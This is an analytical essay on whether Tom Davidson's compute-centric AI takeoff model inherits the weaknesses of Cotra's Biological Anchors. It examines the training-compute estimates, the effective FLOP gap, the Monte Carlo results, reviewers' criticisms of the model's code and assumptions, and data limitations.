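# Does Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model inherit the weaknesses of Biological Anchors?

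## What Davidson's model took from Biological Anchors

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from handling a modest share of human mental work to being able to handle all of it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to estimate how long that period will last. The report extended Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Both reports came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

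Davidson slightly modified Cotra's estimate of how much computation would suffice to train AGI and used it in his model. Nobody has trained such a system, so Cotra's estimate rests on analogies with brains and evolution. If it is a guess, Davidson's forecast may be a guess too, however careful the rest of his model is.

How much this matters depends on which of the two forecasts in Davidson's model we consider. The timeline is the date when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff length is the number of years from when AI could readily automate 20% of those tasks to that date. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year. An error in the training requirement clearly shifts the date, but its effect on takeoff length is less obvious.

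### How Bio Anchors arrives at a date

Bio Anchors has three components, which Davidson's forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes. The first is the training requirement, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train the AI system with 2020 algorithms. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers that requirement at a steady rate. The third is the growth of the largest training run as chips get cheaper and developers spend more. In the model, AI arrives in the year when the largest run is big enough to meet the requirement.

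A rough calculation shows how the parts interact. Suppose the requirement is 1e36 FLOP (a one followed by 36 zeros) and some developer will eventually pay $100 billion. In 2020 a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP, so that budget would have bought 1e28. Better algorithms and cheaper chips have to supply the other eight orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), which is about 27 doublings. If algorithms and chips each double in efficiency every 2.5 years, that takes 33 years, until 2053. Davidson gives a similar date, 2050, for Bio Anchors with the same requirement. Under these assumptions, each further OOM on the requirement adds about four years.

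### Where the training requirement comes from

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the brain's role in the method as a "proof of concept": some amount of computation produced human intelligence, so a similar amount might produce a machine version. But there are several ways to count the brain's computation, and Cotra used six, giving each a probability of being roughly right.

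| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32, times 1,000 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per data point | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, minutes to days per data point | 3e34 | 30% |
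| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, hours to years per data point | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra starts from a brain running at about 1e15 FLOP per second and adds one OOM, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Current network architectures then imply a model of about 3e14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The training cost follows from a formula:

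Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters. H is the horizon length, which is how long the model must "think" before it can learn from a data point whether it did well. The model needs K × P^α data points, with α around 0.8. In one of Cotra's examples, a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain learns to pick up new video games as fast as a person does. With 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per second and a horizon of one hour, training it takes about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million of computing at 2020 prices.

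Most of the uncertainty comes from horizon length, which Cotra thought could plausibly be anything from one second to several years. The case for long horizons is that a transformative system must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and evolution needed whole generations to select for better learners. The case for short horizons is that imitating experts, using human feedback and splitting long tasks into small steps could replace years of experience. The median is seven orders of magnitude higher with long horizons than with short ones.

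The remaining anchors are cruder. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies 1e15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 1e24, then adds three OOMs because existing systems already needed far more data than a person sees. Cotra trusted this anchor least, because if it were right, some company could probably have trained a transformative model already, and none had. For the same reason, Cotra ruled out anything below 1e23 FLOP in every distribution and reduced the probability of values up to 1e27. For the evolution anchor, Cotra treats the average ancestor as a worm with a tiny nervous system, assumes that 1e21 such animals are alive at any time, and counts their computation over 1e16 seconds. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumes that researchers could search over compact "recipes" for brains, as evolution did. Cotra doubted this anchor too, since by the same logic a model that learns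 video games should have cost about $2 million to train, and nobody had trained one.

### Why critics distrusted it

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach. Yudkowsky argued that how much computation AGI needs depends on how much its builders know, and that nobody has the curve linking the two. Biology supplies one point on that curve, for a process that uses computation quite differently from any AI. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that AGI will arrive when computers get 20 watts. Yudkowsky added that estimates based on today's best-known method will tend to be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and keep the ones they find.

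Bio Anchors does account for better methods, by assuming that the computation required falls steadily over time. Yudkowsky called this a tunable parameter and tested it against the past. If the requirement halved every two or three years, the techniques of 2006 could have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation used for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Yudkowsky found that absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks of more than a few layers.

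Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions about how transformative AI will come about that the report explicitly does not make. He is partly right, because Cotra asked how much compute would be enough, not what developers will actually do. But an amount that would be enough is an upper bound on the amount needed, and the forecast uses it as a central estimate.

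Other critics worried more about the spread of the estimates than about the method. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett called the report the most useful on the subject so far, but doubted that a distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit tenfold, and changed the rates of progress in chips and algorithms, and the median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it seems, because some of those changes make the date earlier and others make it later.

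The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the objection that bears most directly on Davidson's model. According to Alexander's summary in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), nostalgebraist saw the elaborate Biological Anchors model as a wrapper around one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist also noted, almost as an aside, that the forecast of algorithmic progress had little support. Cotra had openly said that this component had the least research behind it. Its main source was one paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that progress on a narrow benchmark probably overstates progress towards transformative AI.

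### How the Full Takeoff Model works

In Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), as in Biological Anchors, the compute required to train advanced AI falls over time while the compute used in the largest training run rises. But in the FTM, the speed of both changes depends on how capable AI has already become. The simulation repeats the same sequence at each time step.

1. It computes effective compute, which is physical computation adjusted for how much better algorithms have become since 2020. For the largest training run this equals software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.
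2. It converts effective compute into a share of tasks. In Davidson's best-guess scenario 1e36 effective FLOP gives AGI, defined as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and 1e32 gives AI that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The distance between the two, here four OOMs, is the effective FLOP gap. The model interpolates in between, and checks that there are enough chips to run the AI in place of the people now doing the work.
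3. It works out what that automation adds to output and research. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Output rises further if AI does its half in great abundance, though the human half increasingly holds things back. With a share x automated, output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1−x) and, on Davidson's best guess, at most 1/(1−x)³. For x = 50% that is a factor of 2 to 8, and for x = 20% it is 1.25 to about 2.
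4. It turns research into progress. Each doubling of all the hardware research ever paid for yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The same doubling in software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.
5. It updates spending. Once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to what AI is worth, and investment accelerates. The share of the world's AI chips in the largest run then triples each year until it reaches a ceiling.

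More effective compute automates more tasks, which speeds up research and enlarges the economy, and both raise effective compute again. Davidson limits this feedback loop by assuming that some tasks need machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace, and that software research needs computing power for experiments. Even with these limits, the loop shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5 in the best-guess scenario.

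### What Davidson kept, changed and added

| Assumption | Bio Anchors | FTM |
|---|---|---|
| Some amount of computation would suffice with 2020 algorithms | Yes | Kept |
| Training requirement | Mixture of six anchors | Same mixture, raised by 1 OOM |
| Chance that more than evolution's computation is needed | 10% | 4% |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | Requirement halves about every 2 to 3 years | 2.5-year doubling as the starting point, then driven by research |
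| Pace of hardware progress | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | Driven by research |
| Spending on the largest run | Grows 3% a year after about $200 billion | After wake-up, keeps doubling every 3 years or so, up to about 1% of world GDP |
| Help from AI before AGI | None | Automates research and the wider economy |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Not modelled | Effective FLOP gap, best guess 4 OOMs |

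Davidson raised the requirement because AGI is a more demanding standard than transformative AI. The cut from 10% to 4% is harder to reconcile with Biological Anchors, since Cotra thought a figure as high as 25% was defensible. The cut removes some of the scenarios in which AGI remains unachievable this century.

Davidson's model relies on the Bio Anchors doubling time for algorithms more than the table suggests. The simulation no longer assumes a fixed rate of progress, but it does assume that each doubling of research produces 1.25 doublings of software. Davidson got that figure by fitting past progress, using the cautious 2.5-year doubling time from Bio Anchors, although most measurements in specific domains gave one to two years. Fitting a one-year doubling time to the same research spending would have given about three doublings of software per doubling of research. The borrowed number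 therefore sets the strength of the feedback loop, which affects both when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. Davidson estimated that a more aggressive value would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

Davidson's model also adds substantially to Bio Anchors. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference between the two forecasts to AI's help before AGI and about two to faster spending, with other changes pushing the date back a little. With the same distribution of training requirements, the median date moves from 2053 to 2043. Unlike Bio Anchors, the FTM also has an option for developers to make up for a smaller training run by letting the trained system think for longer, which takes roughly another five years off the best-guess date.

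### The objection at full strength

A critic can object to the numbers or the structure that the FTM took from Biological Anchors, and these objections need different answers.

The estimate that AGI needs 1e36 effective FLOP affects the length of takeoff as well as the date of AGI. Davidson judged that 1e27 effective FLOP would not be enough to perform 20% of tasks, the point where takeoff begins, so the gap between that point and AGI can be at most nine orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude taken off the requirement lowers that maximum by one. The requirement also determines how much room is left to expand the largest training run once takeoff begins. If AGI is easy to train, that run will still be using a small share of the world's chips, and developers can cross much of the gap just by using more of them. A guess based on biological comparisons therefore affects both the predicted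 date and the predicted speed of takeoff. The requirement is still an input, though, so anyone who thinks 1e36 is too high can enter a lower figure in the public version of the model and see how the results change.

The structural complaint has no such remedy. If AGI depends on some idea that researchers lacked in 2020 and that no amount of computation could have replaced, then "the FLOP that would have sufficed with 2020 algorithms" does not refer to any number, so it cannot be estimated better. Davidson's premise is that experts in 2020, given enough computation and two to five years to experiment with it, could have trained AGI. New ideas then count only as reductions in the computation required. Yudkowsky attacked this step in Bio Anchors, and the FTM depends on it more than Bio Anchors did. Cotra needed effective compute to be a good measure of progress only at the end point, but Davidson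 needs it to be one all the way from 20% of tasks to 100%, because at every step the simulation uses effective compute to calculate how much work AI can do, and from that how fast research will go.

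## What Davidson's own tests show about the borrowed estimate

Davidson's tests show how much each of his model's forecasts changes when someone enters a different number for the borrowed training requirement. The tests assume that effective compute is a good measure of what AI can do, so they can't answer Yudkowsky's objection.

### How the requirement affects takeoff length

A low training requirement limits the effective FLOP gap and leaves more room to expand the largest training run. Davidson's figures show how strong each effect is.

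If takeoff starts above 1e27 effective FLOP, the gap can be at most nine OOMs with a requirement of 1e36 and at most four with a requirement of 1e31. Davidson's best guess of four would then be the largest possible value under the lower requirement. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he leans towards a starting point above 1e28, which would lower the two limits to eight and three.

He also tried a crude extrapolation. The economic value of AI seemed to double about every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold over the same period. Suppose the largest system of 2022, which took about 3e24 FLOP to train, could have added $500 billion a year to the economy, or about 1% of cognitive work. Getting to 20% would take more than four doublings, and so a training run of more than 3e28 FLOP. With a requirement of 1e31, that would leave a gap of only about 2.5 OOMs.

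The limit is less firm than this arithmetic suggests, because Davidson says he would lower the starting point if AGI needed only about 1e30. That seems right, since if AGI is easy, partial automation probably is too. But his estimate of where takeoff starts then depends partly on Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for AGI.

Davidson estimated that developers in 2023 could still have raised the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips by three to four OOMs. He expected that by 2030 they could raise it by only one or two.

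In a simplified version of the model, in which AI does not help with research, halving the gap cuts takeoff by more than half. Suppose developers can gain one OOM by using a larger share of the chips, and better algorithms, better chips and higher total spending together add about 0.4 OOMs a year. With a gap of four OOMs, three have to come from those slower sources, which takes about eight years. With a gap of two OOMs, only one does, and takeoff lasts two to three years.

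### The two Monte Carlo runs

Davidson's main results come from a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model many times with randomly chosen inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 simulations. Each run drew most inputs from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value, with even odds of falling on either side of the best guess. The training requirement came from Cotra's distribution, which Davidson changed slightly.

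Some of the inputs are correlated. If spending on one part of AI grows quickly in a simulation, spending on the other parts usually does too. A high training requirement tends to come with a large gap, because simpler methods may automate 20% of tasks long before AGI if AGI needs long-horizon training. It also tends to come with slower growth in investment, which would start from a higher base. Davidson suspected that he had made these correlations too strong, which would make the extreme results more extreme.

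Some combinations of inputs imply that AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research and development (R&D). Davidson rejected these combinations and drew new values for every input except the training requirement. He kept that value because Cotra had already made low requirements less likely for the same reason, and correcting for it again would have counted the evidence twice.

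This is sensible, but it means that whenever a large gap conflicts with a low training requirement, the gap shrinks. The median gap falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3, and median takeoff falls from about five years to about four. The possibility that AI R&D is easier to automate than the rest of the economy removes roughly another year. So about half of the difference between Davidson's best-guess scenario and his median result comes from fitting the gap to Cotra's distribution. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson mentions that we could instead trust the estimate of the gap and use it to rule out low training requirements, but the Monte Carlo analysis does not do this. The better choice depends on which of the two estimates we trust more, and both are very uncertain.

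Davidson then repeated the analysis with a lower distribution of requirements, whose median was about 1e31 FLOP.

| Percentile | Full automation, Bio Anchors distribution | Full automation, median near 1e31 | Takeoff in years, Bio Anchors distribution | Takeoff in years, median near 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
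| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

Lowering the median requirement by five OOMs brings the median date for full automation forward by almost ten years and shortens median takeoff by a little over one year. Counting from 2023, the wait for full automation falls by nearly half, and takeoff becomes about 40% shorter. These proportions are similar, so takeoff length isn't clearly the safer forecast. If Cotra's estimate is too high, people have less time both before and during takeoff than Davidson's medians suggest.

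Long takeoffs depend especially heavily on the borrowed estimate. The 90th percentile for takeoff length falls from 12.5 years to 6.1. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson says he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model unless AGI needed at least 1e38 FLOP, about the level of Cotra's long-horizon anchor.

The comparison probably understates the effect at this end, because the takeoff figures leave out simulations in which full automation does not arrive by 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis*, the online table of results for the Bio Anchors distribution, gives an 89% chance that it arrives by then, so the figures for that distribution omit about 11% of simulations. Many of these presumably have very high requirements and slow takeoffs. The figures for the lower distribution omit less than 10%.

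The borrowed estimate matters less, at least for the median, if we measure takeoff by AI research instead of the whole economy. Davidson also reports the time between AI that could automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in software and hardware R&D and AI that could automate all of them. The median is 4.3 years with the Bio Anchors distribution and 3.7 with the lower one. The 10th percentile hardly changes (1.6 and 1.7 years), though the 90th still falls from 14.6 to 9.1.

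### Why the dates move less than in Bio Anchors

Davidson also compared the dates from the two models at three fixed training requirements. Each starting point of takeoff in this table is the training requirement minus the gap.

| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | AI can perform 20% of tasks at | Bio Anchors date | FTM date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 | 2050 | 2044 |
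| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 | 2062 | 2050 |

When the compute requirement varies by a factor of a million, the Bio Anchors dates span 19 years and the dates from Davidson's model span 12. The same uncertainty about compute has a smaller effect on the date in Davidson's model because it includes a feedback loop that Bio Anchors lacks. AI is already speeding up progress by the time developers reach the last few orders of magnitude of compute, so they get through those faster than the earlier ones.

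This is a real advantage of Davidson's model, but it is smaller than it looks in the table, because the gap changes from row to row. The requirement rises by six OOMs between the top and bottom rows, while the compute needed for AI to perform 20% of tasks rises by only three. For a given requirement, a larger gap brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful for research earlier. Davidson found that making takeoff two years shorter, with the requirement unchanged, delays full automation by about three years. If he had used a gap of four OOMs in every row, the top date would have been earlier than 2038 and the bottom one later than 2050. He varied the gap because he expects difficult AGI to go with a large one, so some of the stability comes from that expectation and not from the feedback loop.

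The bottom row also contains a mistake. Davidson lists the difference between its two dates as 8 years, but 2050 and 2062 are 12 years apart. If the FTM date is wrong and should be 2054, the FTM range would be 16 years, not much narrower than the 19 years in Bio Anchors.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff length, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for having more researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research.

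Two of the four most important inputs in this ranking, the training requirement and the software returns, depend on Bio Anchors. The training requirement also limits the gap, which ranks second.

The ranking is rough. Epoch AI called it "a superficial sensitivity analysis". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of the report's reviewers pointed out that changing one input at a time can mislead when its effect depends on the values of the others. The reviewer asked for the average effect of each input across all the values the others might take, the combined effect of each pair, and how strongly each input correlated with the results across the Monte Carlo simulations.

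If we lower the training requirement to 1e30 and keep the gap at four OOMs, AI could perform 20% of tasks at 1e26 effective FLOP, which is less than the amount Davidson already considered too small. A test that changes only the requirement can therefore measure its effect in a world he thinks is impossible. An input can also rank highly just because its range is very wide, even if each OOM makes little difference.

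So the training requirement's ranking as the most important input is less certain than it looks, and the reviewer thought the gap was probably more important. The two Monte Carlo runs are better evidence that the requirement matters, because they let the other inputs adjust, but they don't show what share of the uncertainty it causes. Within each run, the 90th percentile for takeoff length is more than ten times the 10th, and some of that spread comes from the training requirement, which varies widely in both.

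### How much Davidson's replies concede

The simplest defence of the FTM is that the training requirement is only an input, and the model will accept a number from anywhere.

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised the width of Cotra's distribution, offered one such number in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023). His method uses language models rather than brains. These models learn by predicting text, and their errors shrink predictably as training compute grows. Barnett used this trend to estimate how much compute a model would need before an expert could no longer reliably tell its writing from a person's over the length of a scientific paper. He argued that such a model could also do the research, because the expert would notice any lack of competence.

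Barnett's central estimate was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and his upper bound was about 1e40. He called the method very speculative and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he suspected the existing models were even worse.

Barnett suggested combining his estimate with Davidson's model but had not yet done so. A commenter on his post replied that the numbers "can just be straightforwardly plugged into Tom's model", and tried it. A requirement of 1e30 gave a date of 2029, and 1e35 gave 2044. The commenter then raised the software returns from 1.25 to 2.5, which seemed to fit the data on algorithmic progress better, and the dates became 2027 and 2033.

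This is a good answer to the objection that the FTM needs brain comparisons, but a weaker one to the objection that nobody knows how much compute is required. Barnett's central range alone produces dates 15 years apart, and it includes the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors. His method, like Cotra's, is also limited because it estimates how much compute would be enough, and developers may find a way to use less.

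The commenter's results also illustrate the reviewer's point about pairs of inputs. Doubling the software returns moved the date two years earlier when the requirement was 1e30 but eleven years earlier when it was 1e35. The commenter was adapting the website's preset scenarios, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But the pattern suggests that errors in the two borrowed inputs can reinforce each other. If Bio Anchors set the requirement too high and also underestimated algorithmic progress, correcting both could move the date by much more than the two to five years Davidson estimated for faster algorithmic progress alone.

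Davidson also argues that some of his conclusions hold even for people who reject the compute-centric framework. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives several reasons to expect a fast takeoff that do not involve Cotra's estimate. One is that spending could grow a lot. The world was then spending about $100 billion a year on hardware R&D and about $20 billion on AI software R&D, while AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks might add $10 trillion a year to the economy. Another is that AI would already be helping with research by then. Davidson guessed that it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D, making progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

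These arguments make a takeoff of a few years plausible without any figure for the training requirement. But at least one of Davidson's other arguments relies on biology. He notes that human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and that a model three times as large might need only ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of our cognitive work, the gap might be as small as one OOM. Anyone who distrusts Cotra's use of brains has reason to distrust this argument too. The conclusions that hold up best mostly give a direction, such as that takeoff will be faster if AGI is easier to develop. To turn them into a number of years, Davidson still needs an estimate of how difficult AGI is.

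Finally, Davidson adjusted the model's output by eye to get his own forecast, and described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". His median takeoff stayed at about three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years. He made takeoffs of less than a year about ten percentage points more likely, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, moving workers to new tasks and gathering data.

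Those corrections are reasonable, but none of them allows for the possibility that Cotra's distribution is in the wrong place. In his forum post, Davidson personally put the probability of a takeoff in less than a year at about 25%, using his usual median requirement of 1e36. With a median of 1e31, he would have put it at about 40%. That increase is larger than the ten points he had added mainly for sudden jumps.

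## Criticisms that a different compute estimate does not answer

Anyone who distrusts Cotra's estimate can enter another training requirement into Davidson's model. But the model still has to turn each level of effective compute into a share of tasks, and it still leaves out data shortages, delays in adopting AI and the possible need for new kinds of algorithm. Davidson inherited some of these weaknesses from Bio Anchors and introduced others himself.

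### The evidence for the gap

Bio Anchors had no equivalent of the effective FLOP gap. Davidson had little direct evidence for the gap's size, so he weighed several rough arguments.

| Evidence | Implied gap | Uses brains or Bio Anchors? |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement and the limits of current AI | Under about 9 OOMs | Yes |
| How AI improves with training compute | About 5 OOMs | No |
| How ability varies with brain size | About 2 OOMs | Yes |
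| Practical difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | No |
| Horizon length | Over 5 OOMs | Yes |
| Overall | About 4 OOMs (range 1 to 8) | Partly |

Davidson based his estimate of five OOMs on language models. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, and 300 × 300 is about five OOMs. He also looked at trends in language benchmarks, which suggest that models will solve some benchmarks about four OOMs earlier than others. He expected a wider spread across real jobs, which are more varied.

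The estimate of two OOMs is based on human brain size and IQ. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would, on a very bold extrapolation, add about 120. Davidson thought that would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, or two OOMs more. Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, suggests a larger gap. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second data points but needs month-long ones for the rest, the gap is more than five OOMs.

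So biology enters the model a second time, and replacing the 1e36 figure doesn't remove it. It most affects the upper end of the range, because Davidson thought a gap much above five OOMs was hard to reconcile with the evidence on IQ and brain size.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains the most detailed criticism of this evidence. The gap is supposed to compare the useful tasks that are easiest for AI with the hardest. The reviewer objected that some of Davidson's evidence instead compares levels of skill within one domain. The compute needed to take a Go program from beginner to champion could overstate the gap, because only the best players can make a living from Go. It could also understate the gap, because it leaves out how much harder other work is for AI. AI had already overtaken the best people in some domains when it could barely begin on others.

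The reviewer also thought Davidson had combined the evidence wrongly. The brain comparison gives some idea of how much harder demanding work is than simple work. But tasks also differ in how hard they are for machines compared with people, and this can only widen the gap, so the brain figure is a lower bound. The reviewer said the spread between benchmarks is also a lower bound. If the gap is at least two OOMs by one argument and at least four by another, it is at least four, not three.

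This objection seems right. Davidson himself noted that the brain comparison ignores AI's comparative advantage on some tasks, but he still used it as a reason to doubt large gaps. A lower bound on the gap is not a reason to doubt that the gap is large. The bound may also be lower than two OOMs. Davidson assumed that larger brains need more training data, and the reviewer found some support for this across species but none among people. Without that assumption, the bound falls to about one OOM.

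The true gap could be much larger than four OOMs. Davidson noted that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, took about 2e23 FLOP to train by reinforcement learning (trial and error), while GPT-1, an early language model of similar size, took about 1e19. The reviewer suggested that if some useful tasks need reinforcement learning, this difference might add to the spread between language tasks, making the total gap more than eight OOMs. In Davidson's simplified model, where AI doesn't help with research, crossing eight OOMs would take about 17 years, compared with eight years for four OOMs.

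A lower training requirement makes this problem worse. At 1e31 FLOP, Davidson's limits allow a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude, which is the reviewer's minimum.

### Whether better algorithms act like extra compute

Davidson's FTM inherits from Bio Anchors the assumption that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, every FLOP counts as ten, whether the training run is small or enormous.

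The reviewer argued that some algorithms help more at larger scale, citing measurements that Droppo and Elibol published in 2021. They compared transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, with the older LSTM networks. Errors fell faster with compute for transformers, and the two curves crossed at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Beyond that point, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer follows this rule:

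LSTM compute / 3.5e18 = (transformer compute / 3.5e18)^1.18

A transformer performs as well as an LSTM with about ten times the compute at 1e24 FLOP, and about 1,400 times the compute at 1e36. Someone who measured the advantage at 1e24 and applied it at 1e36 would underestimate it by a factor of about 150. The reviewer estimated that with three such advances before AGI, the error could reach a factor of several million.

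This is one comparison between two architectures, and nobody has tested whether the curves hold near 1e36. The reviewer cited other measurements in which algorithms improved faster on harder tasks, but one of the data sets showed no clear trend. Still, the argument undermines Cotra's reason for choosing a slow rate of algorithmic progress, which was that narrow benchmarks probably overstate progress towards transformative AI. If algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales, small benchmarks understate that progress, and AGI would come sooner than in either model.

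### How the code spreads out automation

The training requirement and the gap determine when AI can perform 100% and 20% of tasks. Davidson also needed the points between 20% and 100% and below 20%, partly because investment accelerates once AI can perform 6% of tasks. A critic who examined the model's code found that it calculates all of these points from the same two inputs. For each of several shares of tasks, the code divides the training requirement by a different power of the seventh root of the gap, then interpolates between the results.

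This has an odd consequence when both the requirement (R) and the gap change. Suppose we still think larger language models could do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP, but come to believe that the hardest tasks need far more reinforcement learning. We would then raise R from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP, and the gap from 1e4 to 1e7 to keep the 20% threshold at 1e32.

| Share of tasks | Davidson's formula | R = 1e36, gap = 1e4 | R = 1e39, gap = 1e7 | R = 1e39, gap = 1e7, critic's formula |
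|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | R | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | R/u^4 | 5.2e33 | 1e35 | 5.1e36 |
| 20% | R/u^7 | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | R/u^8.5 | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | R/u^9.5 | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 | 3.7e30 |
| First tasks | R/u^10.5 | 1e30 | 3.2e28 | 1e30 |

The 5% threshold falls by a factor of about 12, although we learned nothing about easy tasks. Wake-up and the extra investment then come about 2.5 years earlier. In the model, investors get excited sooner because the last tasks are harder.

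The critic wrote an alternative formula that reproduces Davidson's best-guess thresholds but sets each threshold below 20% as a fixed share of the 20% threshold. With the new inputs, the early milestones do not change, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. Part of that increase presumably comes from the 50% threshold, which is about 50 times higher under the alternative formula.

Davidson's formula also causes problems when the gap is very small. Suppose a new technique takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them at 1e32 FLOP. Then u is about 1, and every threshold is at 1e32, including the one for the first tasks. Wake-up comes three years later than in the best-guess scenario, so AGI arrives only a little over a year earlier. With the alternative formula, the wake-up date doesn't change and AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier.

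Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together after 20%, they are probably more bunched together before it too. That is a reasonable guess if we know nothing else, but it doesn't justify keeping the ratio fixed regardless of why we change the gap. The ratio also conflicts with Davidson's own expectation that the distance from about 1% to 20% was at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. The code makes the whole stretch below 20% half as long as the stretch above it. The critic found that correcting this made the model's forecast of AGI a little over two years earlier.

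This weakness comes entirely from Davidson's model, but it affects anyone who replaces Cotra's compute estimate. When Davidson compares dates for different training requirements, he pairs 1e36 FLOP with a gap of four orders of magnitude and 1e39 FLOP with a gap of six. The formula therefore puts the first automated tasks at exactly 1e30 FLOP in both cases, and the wake-up threshold only about doubles. The dates are more stable partly because the code hardly moves the point at which investment takes off.

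*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner. The critic also disputed this takeaway, which Davidson thought should hold even for people who reject the framework. It holds in the model when only the gap changes. But if takeoff is slow because harder tasks resist automation, those tasks may also hold back research more, and letting AI think for longer may not make up for a smaller training run. When the critic changed all three inputs and kept the requirement at 1e36, takeoff became slower and AGI came later.

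### Data, deployment and other delays

Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* accepts the FTM's central feedback loop but gives five arguments for later dates. They concern data, abstract reasoning, economic growth, research efficiency and the supply of chips from Taiwan.

Bio Anchors already had the data problem. Cotra's formula counts the data points a model needs, but only to calculate the compute required to process them. Kannegieter argued that good data might become scarcer. AI-generated text was filling the web, and models trained on it can lose the rarer patterns in human writing. Copyright suits might force developers to abandon some datasets, and publishers such as *The New York Times* were withdrawing their work. A lower training requirement would help a little, since smaller runs generally need less data, but it wouldn't provide data for jobs that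 nobody has recorded.

In answer to a reader's questions, Davidson called the omission of data "a significant limitation". He told Kannegieter that AI-generated data might be better than random internet text. In his report he left the effect on takeoff open, since it depends on how quickly developers can get more data. That seems fair, but he also noted that, unlike the other inputs, high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. That makes a delay more likely than a speed-up unless synthetic data works well.

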